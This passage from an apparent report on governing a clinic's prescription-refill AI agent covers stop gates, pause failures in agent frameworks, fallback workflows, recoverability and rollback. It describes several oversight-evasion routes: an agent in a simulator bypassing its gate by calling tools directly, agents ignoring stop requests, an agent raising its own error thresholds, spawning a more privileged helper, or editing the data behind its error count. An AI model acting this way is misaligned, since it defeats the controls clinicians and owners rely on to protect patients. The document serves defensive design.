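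Revoking credentials can stop an agent that bypasses the gate, as one did in Chen and colleagues' simulator by writing a program to call its tools directly. But some systems check only whether a credential has expired, so a revoked credential keeps working until then. An eight-hour credential could let the agent handle another 95 requests, while a five-minute one would limit that to about one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes short-lived credentials that carry only the permissions an action needs.

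### Actions already under way

A stop order may arrive when the agent is halfway through a renewal. The outcome then depends on whether the agent has passed the commit point, which Khan (2026) defines in *Stop Means Stop* as the point after which a tool can't undo its action by itself. A renewal reaches this point when the pharmacy's system accepts it.

- If the renewal hasn't reached the pharmacy, the gate blocks it and the request goes to the staff worklist.
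- If the pharmacy has accepted the renewal, the pause doesn't affect it. Staff have to check it and, if necessary, reverse it.
- If the agent sent the renewal but received no reply, nobody knows whether it arrived. Staff or software should check with the pharmacy before sending it again, because a repeat could give the patient a double supply.

Attaching a unique number to each renewal reduces the last risk, because the pharmacy's system can then recognise and ignore a second copy. Tallam's design saves this number at the commit point, along with the contents of the call and a copy of the agent's state.

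A pause can also leave a task unfinished. If the agent has sent a renewal but hasn't yet written the note in the patient's record, another clinician might see no sign of the renewal and prescribe the drug again. The owners need to decide in advance whether the gate will let the agent finish the note or a member of staff will write it from the log.

The pause controls in agent software don't reliably stop actions under way. Khan tested six widely used frameworks (toolkits for building agents), including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action scheduled in the same step went ahead during the pause, so clicking "reject" came too late to prevent it.

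For example, a patient might ask to renew a blood thinner and a thyroid tablet. The agent asks a clinician to confirm the blood thinner and sends the thyroid renewal in the same step. The clinician notices that the agent has opened the wrong patient's record and rejects the blood thinner renewal, but the thyroid renewal has already gone to the pharmacy.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 due later did. Actions therefore get through for only one step, but no reviewer can react fast enough to stop them.

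Cancelling a task was also unreliable. Each of the six frameworks had at least one configuration in which an action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming after an approval repeated an action that the program had completed before the pause. A repeated action of this kind could cause the refill agent to issue the same prescription twice.

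How often this happens in practice is less clear. Khan gave several language models ten tasks that made the risky pattern possible. GPT-4o produced it in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, while one DeepSeek model never did in 975 runs. When Khan connected models to a real framework, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, including every run with the pattern. On more natural customer-service tasks, however, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. Newer models may produce the pattern more or less often, but the fault will remain until the frameworks' developers fix it.

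### Why the stop has to sit outside the agent

Telling an agent to stop is not enough, because it may not comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents obey policy messages from the server they are using, such as a notice that automated access is unwelcome. Across five agents from three vendors, compliance depended strongly on the model. The paper found no clear evidence that agents could act on a request to slow down. According to the paper, such messages work only if the agent cooperates, and stopping a running agent requires ending its process and revoking its credentials.

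Khan's solution is an external gate called SoundGate. It holds every action during a pause, permanently blocks rejected actions, lets each action happen only once and blocks anything that arrives from a cancelled run. In Khan's tests, it prevented all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made. Khan designed both the tests and the solution, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

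SoundGate's guarantee also depends on every action passing through the gate. If the refill agent could send renewals through an electronic fax service that bypasses the gate, the gate couldn't stop them. The medical group could close this gap by storing the credentials for every prescription route in the gate and never giving them to the agent.

The agent also must not be able to edit its own thresholds or permissions, because it could then disable the alarm. An agent told to clear a backlog and given access to the settings might raise the error limit without any bad intent, because that gets requests moving again. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) therefore forbids the software that runs an agent from changing the baseline for its own checks while it is running.

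Tallam applies a similar rule to permissions. An agent can give another agent only permissions it already has, and the system treats any rule that would add to them as invalid. The refill agent therefore couldn't bypass its limits by creating a helper with permission to renew controlled drugs.

The data behind a threshold need the same protection. If the monitor counted errors from notes that the agent writes, the agent could lower the count without changing the threshold. Pharmacists should record their classifications in a system that the agent can't edit.

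Some pauses can safely end by themselves. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* allows automatic recovery if the measure that caused the halt returns to normal within a fixed time, and otherwise requires a decision from an authority outside the system. Automatic recovery suits a lost connection to the pharmacy, because software can check that the connection is back. It doesn't suit a serious-error alarm, because a paused agent makes no errors, so its weekly error count would soon fall below the limit even if nobody had fixed the fault.

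### Six ways to intervene

Tallam's five-plane architecture is a general design for controlling agents while they work. One layer, or plane, makes decisions and the other four enforce them. Tallam calls the deciding layer the "reasoning plane", but it is a policy program separate from the agent's own reasoning. The enforcing layers control which systems the agent can contact, which credentials it holds, which computers it can run on and which data it can read. By default, an action doesn't go ahead if an enforcing layer that must approve it in advance can't do so, which engineers call "failing closed".

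Besides simply allowing an action, the deciding layer can intervene in six ways.

| Intervention | What it does | What the software must be able to do | Example for the refill agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition is met or a time limit expires | Save the agent's state and resume from it | Hold a renewal while the gate rechecks the allergy list |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person or another authority | Track pending decisions, notify the right person and return the answer to the agent | Ask a clinician about a possible drug interaction |
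| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Change permissions mid-task in every system that checks them | Limit the agent to one patient's medication list |
| Modify | Rewrites an action before it takes effect | Intercept the action and substitute another | Cut a 90-day renewal to 30 days |
| Defer | Delays an action until a condition holds, with a deadline | Watch for the condition, and decide again if the deadline passes | Wait until 5 pm for today's blood test result |
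| Rollback | Returns a task to an earlier saved state and offsets completed actions | Save the state before each action and have a compensating action ready | Return to the point before a renewal and cancel it |

Tallam's version of a pause would be risky in a clinic, because the agent resumes when the time limit expires. A renewal waiting for a clinician could go ahead just because the clinician was busy. The refill agent's owners should instead have the request escalate to another person when the pause expires.

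Rollback requires the most from the software. In this design, it applies to a single task and doesn't restore an earlier version of the agent. Some actions can't be offset, such as a message that a patient has already read and followed. Tallam would require the agent's policy to authorise such actions explicitly.

Tallam identifies seven points at which the system can intervene, from the agent's first plan to the final log entry. Checking the plan catches problems earliest, but most current agent software gives outside programs little access to the plan. Existing systems most often check at the commit point, which is the last point at which blocking an action is enough. A gate there is a sensible minimum for the refill agent.

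Tallam built and measured only the core of the policy program, and hasn't tested the whole design on a live agent. For now, the list is most useful for questioning suppliers. If a product can't save and restore an agent's state, for example, it can end a task but can't properly pause it.

### Choosing how much to stop

Hospital leaders on a panel reported by the AHA described autonomy as "a dial, not a switch". To adjust autonomy by degrees, the medical group needs several levels of response that it has tested in advance.

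- End one session if the evidence concerns a single conversation, such as one in which the agent seems to have pressured a patient into agreeing.
- Disable one function if the errors share a drug, a tool or a clinic.
- Suspend the whole service if the agent may be matching requests to the wrong patients, has reached the record system by an unapproved route, or has caused severe harm that nobody can yet explain.

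*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) suggests factors for deciding how closely to oversee consumer health chatbots, including how severe and urgent the harm could be, whether it is reversible and how many people the system reaches. The same factors can help a medical group decide how much of an agent to stop. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the group should start with a wide stop and narrow it as staff learn more. If the harm is mild and easy to correct, the group can start by stopping one session and widen the stop if the problem recurs.

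Software can widen a restriction automatically. For instance, it could disable a function after ending two sessions for the same reason within 24 hours. If unrelated problems end one session every two weeks for a given reason, two will fall within 24 hours by chance about twice a year. That is probably an acceptable number of unnecessary restrictions.

A restriction can create a new danger. If the owners cut off the agent's access to pharmacy history but let it keep renewing drugs, it will renew them without being able to check which drugs the patient already has. The owners should remove tools that make changes before tools that only read data, and test each restricted mode before launch.

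### When software should decide and when a person should

The main argument for automatic stops is speed, as the unread Friday email shows. Another reason not to rely on people as the main safeguard is that they are "terrible at vigilance" of algorithms and there aren't enough of them, according to Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*.

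The main arguments for having a person decide whether to stop the agent are false alarms and lost service. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that triggering a stop too aggressively or without clear standards could cause disruption and economic harm. He was talking about developers shutting off whole models, but a medical group that stops an agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

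The two arguments conflict less if software pauses the agent and a person quickly reviews the pause. If a clinician can review it within two hours, and the short delay does a tenth of the harm per patient that the owners assumed earlier, their threshold for pausing falls from a 20% chance of deterioration to 2%. Software can then act on much weaker evidence. On a weekend when no one can review the pause, the threshold would return to 20% or go higher.

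Each pause also takes up a clinician's time. If the agent pauses several times a day, clinicians will probably start releasing it without checking first.

A reasonable way to divide the triggers is as follows.

- Software pauses the agent by itself if a record establishes a stop event or a score crosses a line that the owners agreed in advance.
- A person decides if the evidence needs clinical judgement, but has a fixed time to do so. If nobody answers, software pauses the agent and sends urgent requests to the on-call clinician.
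- Any clinician can pause the agent at any time without asking permission, but only named people can restart it.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* supports the last rule, saying that clinicians must be able to interrupt an agent easily at any point and that hospitals should treat overrides as a normal part of working with one. A nurse who has to justify a pause beforehand may hesitate, and a needless hour-long pause delays only about 12 requests.

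### How stops fail

An outage can disable the agent and its monitor together. If the agent comes back first, it may work through its backlog while its errors go uncounted, and the missing data could be mistaken for a week with few errors. To prevent this, the monitor can send the gate a signal every minute, and the gate can block new actions after three missed signals. If the monitor is down for four hours a month, this would delay about 48 requests, which is acceptable. The monitor also depends on pharmacists to classify errors. If they fall behind, the score can't rise, so a growing number of unreviewed renewals should trigger its own alert.

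An alert may reach nobody if the on-call list names someone who has left or the message goes to a shared inbox. A monthly test call outside office hours would reveal this. The gate has already blocked the agent, so a missed alert doesn't expose more patients to the fault, but it does leave patients waiting for their drugs.

A stop that nobody has rehearsed may not work. *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), a report from the investment firm Team8, says that Visa holds regular "disaster days" and that Netflix randomly disables its own servers to test recovery. The report argues that healthcare, by contrast, has largely assumed failures will be rare and staff can return to manual work.

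The refill agent's owners could submit a request from an invented patient with a severe allergy and check that the gate blocks the renewal. They could also issue a stop order during working hours and count the actions that take effect afterwards. A stop that fails about one time in four could still pass all ten of ten rehearsals, so the owners should run the technical test hundreds of times in a copy of the system and use live rehearsals mainly to test the parts that depend on people.

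Staff may also learn to ignore alarms. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* describes this problem with traditional alerts for sudden kidney injury, which often produce many vague notifications without clear priorities. The medical group could reserve phone calls for alarms that need an immediate decision and put the rest in a daily list. If clinicians release the agent within a minute of every alarm, the group needs to review both the alarms and the clinicians' responses.

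Finally, the agent may stop because its supplier withdraws the underlying model. ITPro reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The bill hasn't become law, but a supplier's outage would affect a clinic in the same way as a forced shutdown. So when the model stops responding, the owners' software should move the queue to staff and call the on-call clinician, as it would after any other stop.

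### What health systems say they have built

Hospital leaders have mostly described their controls in interviews and at conferences, so these accounts are self-reports. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review, September) that health technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health in Indiana, say an AI tool's kill switch is now designed before launch. That is the right time, because an external gate is much harder to add once an agent holds its own credentials for several systems.

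Parkview also sorts AI tools into high, medium and low risk, its chief medical information officer says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous rounds of validation, while scheduling assistants get a lighter review. WakeMed, in North Carolina, said in the same article that it had always kept a person between the AI and the patient.

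Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses triggers before deployment as well as during care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents* reports that Emory's clinical departments can make many of their own decisions about AI, but must seek more oversight for a tool that acts as an agent or deals with patients on its own. Emory's agents also help monitor patients' blood pressure at home and pass readings outside the safe range to a person. This trigger escalates individual cases, and it wouldn't detect an agent that had begun to misread the numbers.

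Rush, a health system in Chicago, relies on staff to notice that kind of fault. Its chief information officer, Jeff Gautney, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that AI can go wrong gradually and that frontline workers need to stay alert and report it. Staff may report problems that no threshold covers, but if they each see only a few cases, they are unlikely to notice an error rate rising from 0.1% to 0.3%.

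In the same article, Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore Health System in New York says that hospitals are much better at adding technology than removing it and may end up with many agents running at once. Stopping one agent may then not be enough. If a second agent tells patients that their refills are on the way, it has to stop or change its message when the refill agent stops.

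## Keeping patients safe while the agent is paused

If the refill agent stops at 5:40 pm on Friday, about 740 requests will arrive before 8 am on Monday. Staff can see those requests in a queue, but the pause also stops work that doesn't appear there, such as reminding a patient about an overdue blood test or checking for replies to a question about dizziness. Patients who relied on the agent's messages have no reason to think it has stopped.

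Many clinics have little else in place to catch what the agent would have caught. *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening Test* surveyed doctors and other practitioners and found that few had software that flagged overdue follow-up. For cervical screening, 14.5% had alerts that went to them and 26.2% had alerts that went to a colleague. Results can also go unread. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined 1,654 radiology reports on patients sent home from an Australian emergency department. Before the hospital introduced an electronic system to track the reports, nearly 30% had no record that a clinician had acknowledged them.

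### What hospital outages have shown

The closest evidence on pausing an agent comes from hospitals whose computer systems failed. An outage usually disables much more than one agent, so it probably does more harm than a pause would, but in both cases staff suddenly have to do by hand what software did before.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 316 harms to patients from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit. The patients most at risk were those with emergencies such as strokes, where minutes or hours matter, and those who depended on digital services and could deteriorate quickly without them. The second group included people with diabetes and people who rely on prescriptions in the community, and many of the refill agent's patients would belong to it.

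A written procedure doesn't prevent all of these problems. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2017) found 76 reports of safety events during outages of an electronic record system. In 46% of them, staff hadn't followed the outage procedure or there wasn't one. In another 27.6%, staff had carried out the procedure successfully. These percentages don't show how often outages harm patients, because outages that went smoothly produced no reports. About half the reports concerned the laboratory and 14.5% concerned giving patients their drugs, according to Davis's *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*.

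Moving prescriptions onto paper creates errors of its own. An abstract in the proceedings of the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) describes an unplanned outage in intensive care at King's College Hospital in London. Pharmacists later compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy.

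Staff who have never worked without the software are likely to struggle most. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) studied two American hospitals after a ransomware attack shut down every system for about 48 hours. Nurses said they had no formal training for an outage and relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records, which overloaded those colleagues. Laboratory tests took an average of 20 minutes (62%) longer, but those figures come from sparse and inconsistent paper records. In interviews, staff described delays of several hours.

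*What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) describes an English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. An internal review found no harm to patients, but a pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because the usual software checks on samples were missing. Some staff thought that only luck and overtime had prevented a major incident. Junior doctors found it hard to manage without routine blood tests, while many consultants were unperturbed and welcomed a return to clinical judgement. The researchers interviewed only 16 people.

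The hospital had also underestimated how long the outage would last, which delayed its response. Outages vary widely in length. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, 58.1% of the affected hospital services recovered within six hours and 7.8% took more than 48 hours, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. Hospitals that use outage procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. A pause of the refill agent could last an hour if the alarm was false, or weeks if engineers can't find the fault.

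### What a substitute workflow needs

Before launch, the medical group should be able to handle refills without the agent. If each request takes a clinician four minutes, the 2,000 weekly requests would take 133 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs. The group is unlikely to keep three people idle in case of a pause. But only about 200 of the requests are for drugs such as insulin that patients can't safely miss, and an on-call clinician could handle those in less than two hours a day while routine refills wait. After five days, the routine backlog would take about 86 hours to clear, so the group also needs an agreement to bring in more staff for long pauses.

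The rest of the workflow can be fairly simple, as long as someone has prepared it.

- A named service takes over the queue, with a backup and known hours. Clinicians surveyed for *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* rated a standard procedure for covering an absent colleague's results as the most helpful of the improvements on offer. A paused agent is also an absent colleague in this respect.
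- Staff have a read-only list of each patient's drugs, allergies, latest tests and remaining supply, which they can open without the agent.
- Clinicians can prescribe by another route. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that prepared a lookup program and an emergency ordering system for a 90-minute shutdown. Staff placed 22 orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. The shutdown was at 2 am and everyone knew about it beforehand, so a sudden pause on a weekday would be a harder test.
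- Written rules say which patients come first and what can wait. In the English outage, surgeons credited a flow chart of this kind with preventing safety problems.
- Someone takes responsibility for each reminder, unanswered message and pending result that the agent was handling.
- Patients, pharmacies and other departments hear about the pause. During the ransomware attack, doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests because they didn't realise that laboratory staff were doing everything by hand.
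- Staff record what they did and when, then reconcile it with the electronic record afterwards. At one of the two hospitals in the ransomware study, the paper records were too incomplete to analyse.

The people who would run this workflow also have to practise it. *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity* (Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh, 2014) found that most surveyed institutions had adopted only some of the recommended preparations for an outage. Three reported that an outage had injured at least one patient. Some of these outages were planned, so a working substitute is needed even with advance notice.

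### The transfer state and the safe state

A stop order takes effect at once, but a clinician may need an hour to take over. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, practical guidance for healthcare AI, calls the system's behaviour during that gap its transfer state. The system could carry on as before, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe. If the system controls an insulin drip, stopping the drip might be the most dangerous choice, so holding the rate steady for a few minutes could be better. For the refill agent, holding means sending no new renewals while keeping every request visible.

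According to the guidance, owners need to decide how long the transfer state may last. A steady insulin rate is safe only until the patient's blood sugar changes, and a held refill is safe only while the patient has tablets. The medical group could allow two hours for urgent drugs before software calls the backup clinician.

Once a clinician has authority, the system enters what the guidance calls its safe state. It can be off or in "hot standby", where it keeps working in the background so that it can take control again later. In hot standby, the refill agent might still read records and draft renewals without sending them. That would save clinicians time if the fault was in the link to the pharmacy. But if the agent had been opening the wrong patients' records, it should be off, because its drafts would pass those errors on to clinicians.

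York's guidance also distinguishes soft limits from hard limits. A system may cross a soft limit, but crossing it signals that a handover is coming, which gives the clinician time to read the patient's record before having to act. The system must never exceed a hard limit.

### Reversible actions and recoverable care

Reviewers commonly tie an agent's freedom to whether its actions can be undone. Baydili and colleagues, for instance, say that an agent's move from advising to acting should depend on the action's reversibility and consequences. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue that this isn't enough because reversibility concerns only a single action. Recoverability concerns whether anyone can still steer the patient's whole course of care back to something clinically acceptable.

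An action can be impossible to undo even when the patient's care is easy to recover, and vice versa. A pharmacy can't undo handing over the wrong tablets, but the patient's care is easily recoverable if a nurse phones them that evening. Closing a reminder in the record takes one click to reverse, but if it was the only reminder, staff may not know to reopen it until the patient is bleeding.

Care is recoverable only if people and software together can do four things in time: recognise that the agent can no longer continue safely, interrupt it, work out what has happened, and redirect the patient's care. This gets harder the longer the consequences of the agent's actions stay unresolved, the more it has done since a clinician last checked, and the more its earlier actions affect its later ones. A series of actions can therefore become unsafe even if a reviewer would have approved each one.

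Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to correct a patient's care the recovery margin. It has three parts, one of which is how long the patient can safely wait. They propose indicators for each part for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on a regular blood test called the INR.

| Part of the margin | What it covers | Indicators for a patient on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Whether the patient's body and the time window for treatment still allow an effective correction | Latest INR and its trend, signs of bleeding or clotting, changes in health |
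| Operational | Whether staff can monitor, review, reach and rescue the patient in time | Time left until the test deadline, time needed to get and review a result, whether the patient answers and a reviewer is free |
| Epistemic | Whether there is enough reliable information to see the need for a correction and choose one | Age of the INR, completeness of the drug list, source of the dose instructions, proof that the result belongs to this patient |

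Owners shouldn't average the three into one score. If a patient isn't answering the phone, that is a serious operational problem, and an in-range INR from two months ago doesn't make up for it. A missing INR also doesn't mean the patient is well.

### Open obligations and shrinking permissions

Many of an agent's actions create follow-up work. Liu and Liu propose an obligation ledger, which lists each required action with its deadline and the person accountable for it. An entry stays open until someone verifies that the work is done or an authorised person cancels it for a recorded clinical reason. Passing it to a colleague doesn't close it, and the transfer counts only when the colleague accepts. The ledger has to remain intact when the agent is updated or replaced, so pausing the refill agent wouldn't erase the list of patients who still need blood tests.

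A second list shows which monitoring, referral and rescue routes are still open for the patient. It would show, for example, whether the agent had closed the last reminder or cancelled a referral.

Software outside the agent checks both lists against the medical record, and a clinician reviews anything ambiguous. The software checks for missed deadlines even when the agent does nothing, because an overdue test may not produce any event in the agent's log.

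A patient's care reaches a reauthorization boundary when the recovery margin shrinks too far or conditions change so much that delegation is no longer justified. Software then automatically narrows or suspends the agent's permissions until a clinician makes a new decision. A recoverability boundary is the point at which a particular correction is no longer possible. The reauthorization boundary has to come early enough for people to notice the problem, understand it and act before the recoverability boundary.

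The agent's authority for a patient is always in one of four states. For the refill agent, they could work as follows.

| Permission state | What the refill agent could do |
|---|---|
| Delegated execution | Renew the drugs on its list by itself |
| Restricted execution | Message the patient and track overdue tests, but not renew a blood thinner |
| Recommendation-only operation | Draft renewals for a clinician to send |
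| Human control | Nothing, while clinicians handle all requests |

A critical trigger can move the agent straight to human control. In every state, the monitoring, the ledger, the patient's history and the route for calling a clinician should keep working without relying on the agent alone, which engineers call graceful degradation.

### A rescheduled blood test

Liu and Liu illustrate the framework with a patient who takes warfarin after a blood clot in a vein. The patient has been stable but is travelling when the next INR test is due. Under a clinician-approved protocol, the agent briefly postpones the test, continues the same dose, tells the patient the last result was in range, and closes its task of contacting the patient.

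Each step may be reasonable if the patient qualifies for a postponement and monitoring continues. (A good last result isn't enough to qualify, since a new drug or illness can change warfarin's effect.) But closing the task may remove the only reminder, there may be nobody responsible for the new test, and the patient may take the message as proof that all is well.

Suppose the test was due on 1 June, the agent moved it to 7 June, and the protocol allows it no later than 12 June. The owners have set a response buffer of four days: one to reach the patient, two to get the test done and one for a clinician to act on the result.

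1. On 1 June, the ledger gains an entry for the test and its review, with a deadline of 12 June, a clinical owner, a place for the test and a second way to contact the patient. Closing the agent's task doesn't close this entry.
2. On 7 June, no result arrives and the patient doesn't answer. The operational reserve shrinks because staff may not be able to reach the patient, and the epistemic reserve shrinks as the last INR gets older.
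3. On 8 June, only four days remain and nobody has confirmed a test. The supervising software narrows the agent's permissions. The execution gate still lets the agent contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations, but blocks any further postponement or change of dose. The patient keeps taking warfarin, because restricting the agent doesn't change the prescription.
4. The software sends the history to the anticoagulation service, which manages patients on blood thinners, with the last verified INR and dose and the date of each. If nobody there accepts the case within a set time, it goes to a backup service.
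5. A clinician works out what has happened and accepts responsibility for the missing test. Takeover is now complete.
6. The clinician assesses the patient, arranges a test or urgent care, reviews any results and writes a new plan. The ledger entry closes when a result has arrived that matches this patient and this test, a clinician has documented the review, and any follow-up is complete or has an owner.

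The agent gets its permissions back only if a person explicitly restores them. A normal INR result wouldn't trigger this automatically, because it wouldn't show that the patient could be reached next time.

### Why acknowledging an alert is not taking over

A clinician can acknowledge an alert in two seconds without opening the patient's record. If the software treated the acknowledgement as taking over, it would stop calling other people even though nobody had started dealing with the patient.

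Test results can easily go without follow-up. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* cites a review that stresses how hard it is to ensure that results are sent, received, acknowledged and acted upon. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes a randomised trial in which researchers alerted clinicians to delayed follow-up, first by email, then by phone, and finally through their clinical directors. Patients got more timely follow-up and diagnosis, but some clinicians didn't respond, so the alerts needed a backup. Doctors also have a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. In focus groups for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, they said they received many they considered unnecessary.

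Liu and Liu therefore base takeover on I-PASS, a structure that clinicians use to hand patients over to one another. The letters stand for its five parts. For the warfarin patient, the handover could cover:

- Illness severity: no known symptoms, but the last INR is six weeks old and nobody has spoken to the patient since 1 June.
- Patient summary: warfarin after a clot, previously stable, now travelling, with one test postponed by the agent.
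- Action list: contact the patient, get an INR by 12 June and review it, with an owner for each task.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: the usual reminder is gone, and the patient needs urgent care if there is any sign of bleeding or a new clot.
- Synthesis by receiver: the clinician restates the problem and says what they will do.

An alert can't replace the last part, because a clinician who can't restate the problem hasn't yet understood it. For a handover from an agent, Liu and Liu also want the record to include the reason the software narrowed the agent's permissions and the earlier actions that mattered.

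Owners can test handovers by interrupting the agent on purpose. Liu and Liu propose interrupting it at random times, to see how well an ordinary handover works, and close to a reauthorization boundary, when a poor handover would do the most harm. Clinicians would receive one of four sets of information: the medical record alone, the record with the agent's raw log, the record with a structured handover, or the record with a structured handover and extra support for tracking the patient's state. Some clinicians would already know the case (a warm takeover) and others would not (a cold takeover).

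The main measure is the time from the interruption until someone accepts responsibility and can show that they understand the case. Testers would also measure the clinician's workload, the quality of later decisions and how many unfinished tasks the clinician found. The refill agent's owners could put ten unfinished tasks into a copy of the system and count how many a pharmacist finds. If the pharmacist accepts the case in three minutes but finds only six, the takeover was fast but incomplete. Handovers between two clinicians would make a fair comparison, since people also forget to mention things.

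### Can clinicians still do the work?

There is little direct evidence on how well clinicians take over from automation. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* says that researchers have paid minimal attention to switching between automatic and manual control in systems that adjust anaesthetic drugs. In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) randomised 20 anaesthetists to automatic or manual records in a simulator. They knew of only a handful of earlier studies on how automatic record-keeping software affects monitoring.

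The best data come from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen, but they conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics adopted the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients whose procedures were done without AI. The study compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

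Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest loss of skill because some inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

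Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any lost skill may return once doctors stop using AI. A later recovery would help little during a pause, because clinicians have to take over on the first day. A pharmacist who takes over from the refill agent on a Friday evening is probably more like the Polish doctors.

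Spotting a growth on a screen is different from checking a prescription, so neither result applies directly here. Still, the medical group could have staff process 40 randomly chosen requests a week without the agent. Practice alone may not preserve their skill, since the Polish doctors also kept doing some procedures by hand. The group should therefore use those requests to measure the error rate of its fallback, rather than assume that staff are as good as they used to be.

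### How well the framework stands up

Liu and Liu say their framework is conceptual and nobody has validated it in practice. They offer two testable predictions. Low recovery margins should predict failed or late takeovers better than existing measures of illness and task performance. The whole framework should also reduce such failures compared with existing safeguards, without too much extra work or too many needless escalations. Liu and Liu accept that the framework would need rethinking if large enough studies found neither effect. They suggest testing it first in simulations, then running it silently alongside normal care before it controls a live agent.

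Workload is a serious objection. If 2% of the refill agent's weekly requests reached a boundary and each handover took 15 minutes, clinicians would spend ten hours a week on handovers. Tired clinicians might start approving everything. Liu and Liu reply that reviews should focus on the points where the agent's next action matters most, and that owners who can't keep up should give the agent less to do or hire more supervisors instead of turning off safety triggers. Those priorities are right, but the owners could lose much of the time they bought the agent to save.

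Restricting agents could also hurt the patients who have the least access to care. A rural clinic with one part-time pharmacist and a distant laboratory has little operational reserve, so the framework would restrict its agent sooner than it would restrict an agent in a large city. If no clinician is available to take over, patients there may get no care instead of imperfect care. Liu and Liu accept this and say that owners should compare a restriction with the realistic alternative. They also insist that a shortage of clinicians doesn't justify unlimited autonomy, and that health systems should improve access to tests and urgent care where they can. They don't say in their reply how much risk to accept when both choices are bad. The earlier comparison between the harm of delay and the harm of errors can help if the clinic uses its own waiting times.

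The framework's ledger and response buffer are closer to ready for use than its biological reserve. The ledger needs only deadlines, owners and fixed rules, and it would be useful even if the rest of the theory turned out to be wrong. A clinic can calculate a response buffer from how long it usually takes to reach patients and get results. The biological reserve is much harder to measure, and Liu and Liu concede that no one can tell from an INR or a symptom how much time is left to rescue the patient.

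They also expect little benefit for short tasks that end with a clinician's review. A 30-day renewal of a thyroid tablet probably needs only a ledger entry for the next blood test. The full set of boundaries and handovers makes more sense for the roughly 60 blood-thinner requests a week, because a missed test can lead to a bleed and a clinician needs days of warning to prevent it.

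## Restoring an earlier version and undoing the agent's actions

While clinicians handle the refill requests, engineers need to restore a working version of the agent, and other staff need to deal with what the faulty version did. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes an agent's internal state, such as its context and beliefs, from the changes it has made to the world. Engineers can overwrite the internal state, but whether anyone can reverse the changes to the world depends on what the agent did.

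### What engineers need to restore together

An agent's behaviour depends not only on its model but also on its instructions, memory, tools, governance constraints such as permissions, and the orchestration logic that determines what runs when (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*). Behaviour also depends on routing, which determines which version receives each request. If an update changed several of these parts, restoring only some of them creates a combination that nobody has tested.

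| Part that engineers forget to restore | How the refill agent could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | The new model interprets the old instructions differently |
| Instructions | The old model receives instructions written for the new one |
| Tools | The new pharmacy tool expects milligrams, but the old instructions supply a number of tablets |
| Permissions | The old version can renew drugs that the owners added for the new version only |
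| Memory | The old version relies on wrong doses that the faulty version saved |
| Routing | One clinic's requests still go to the faulty version |

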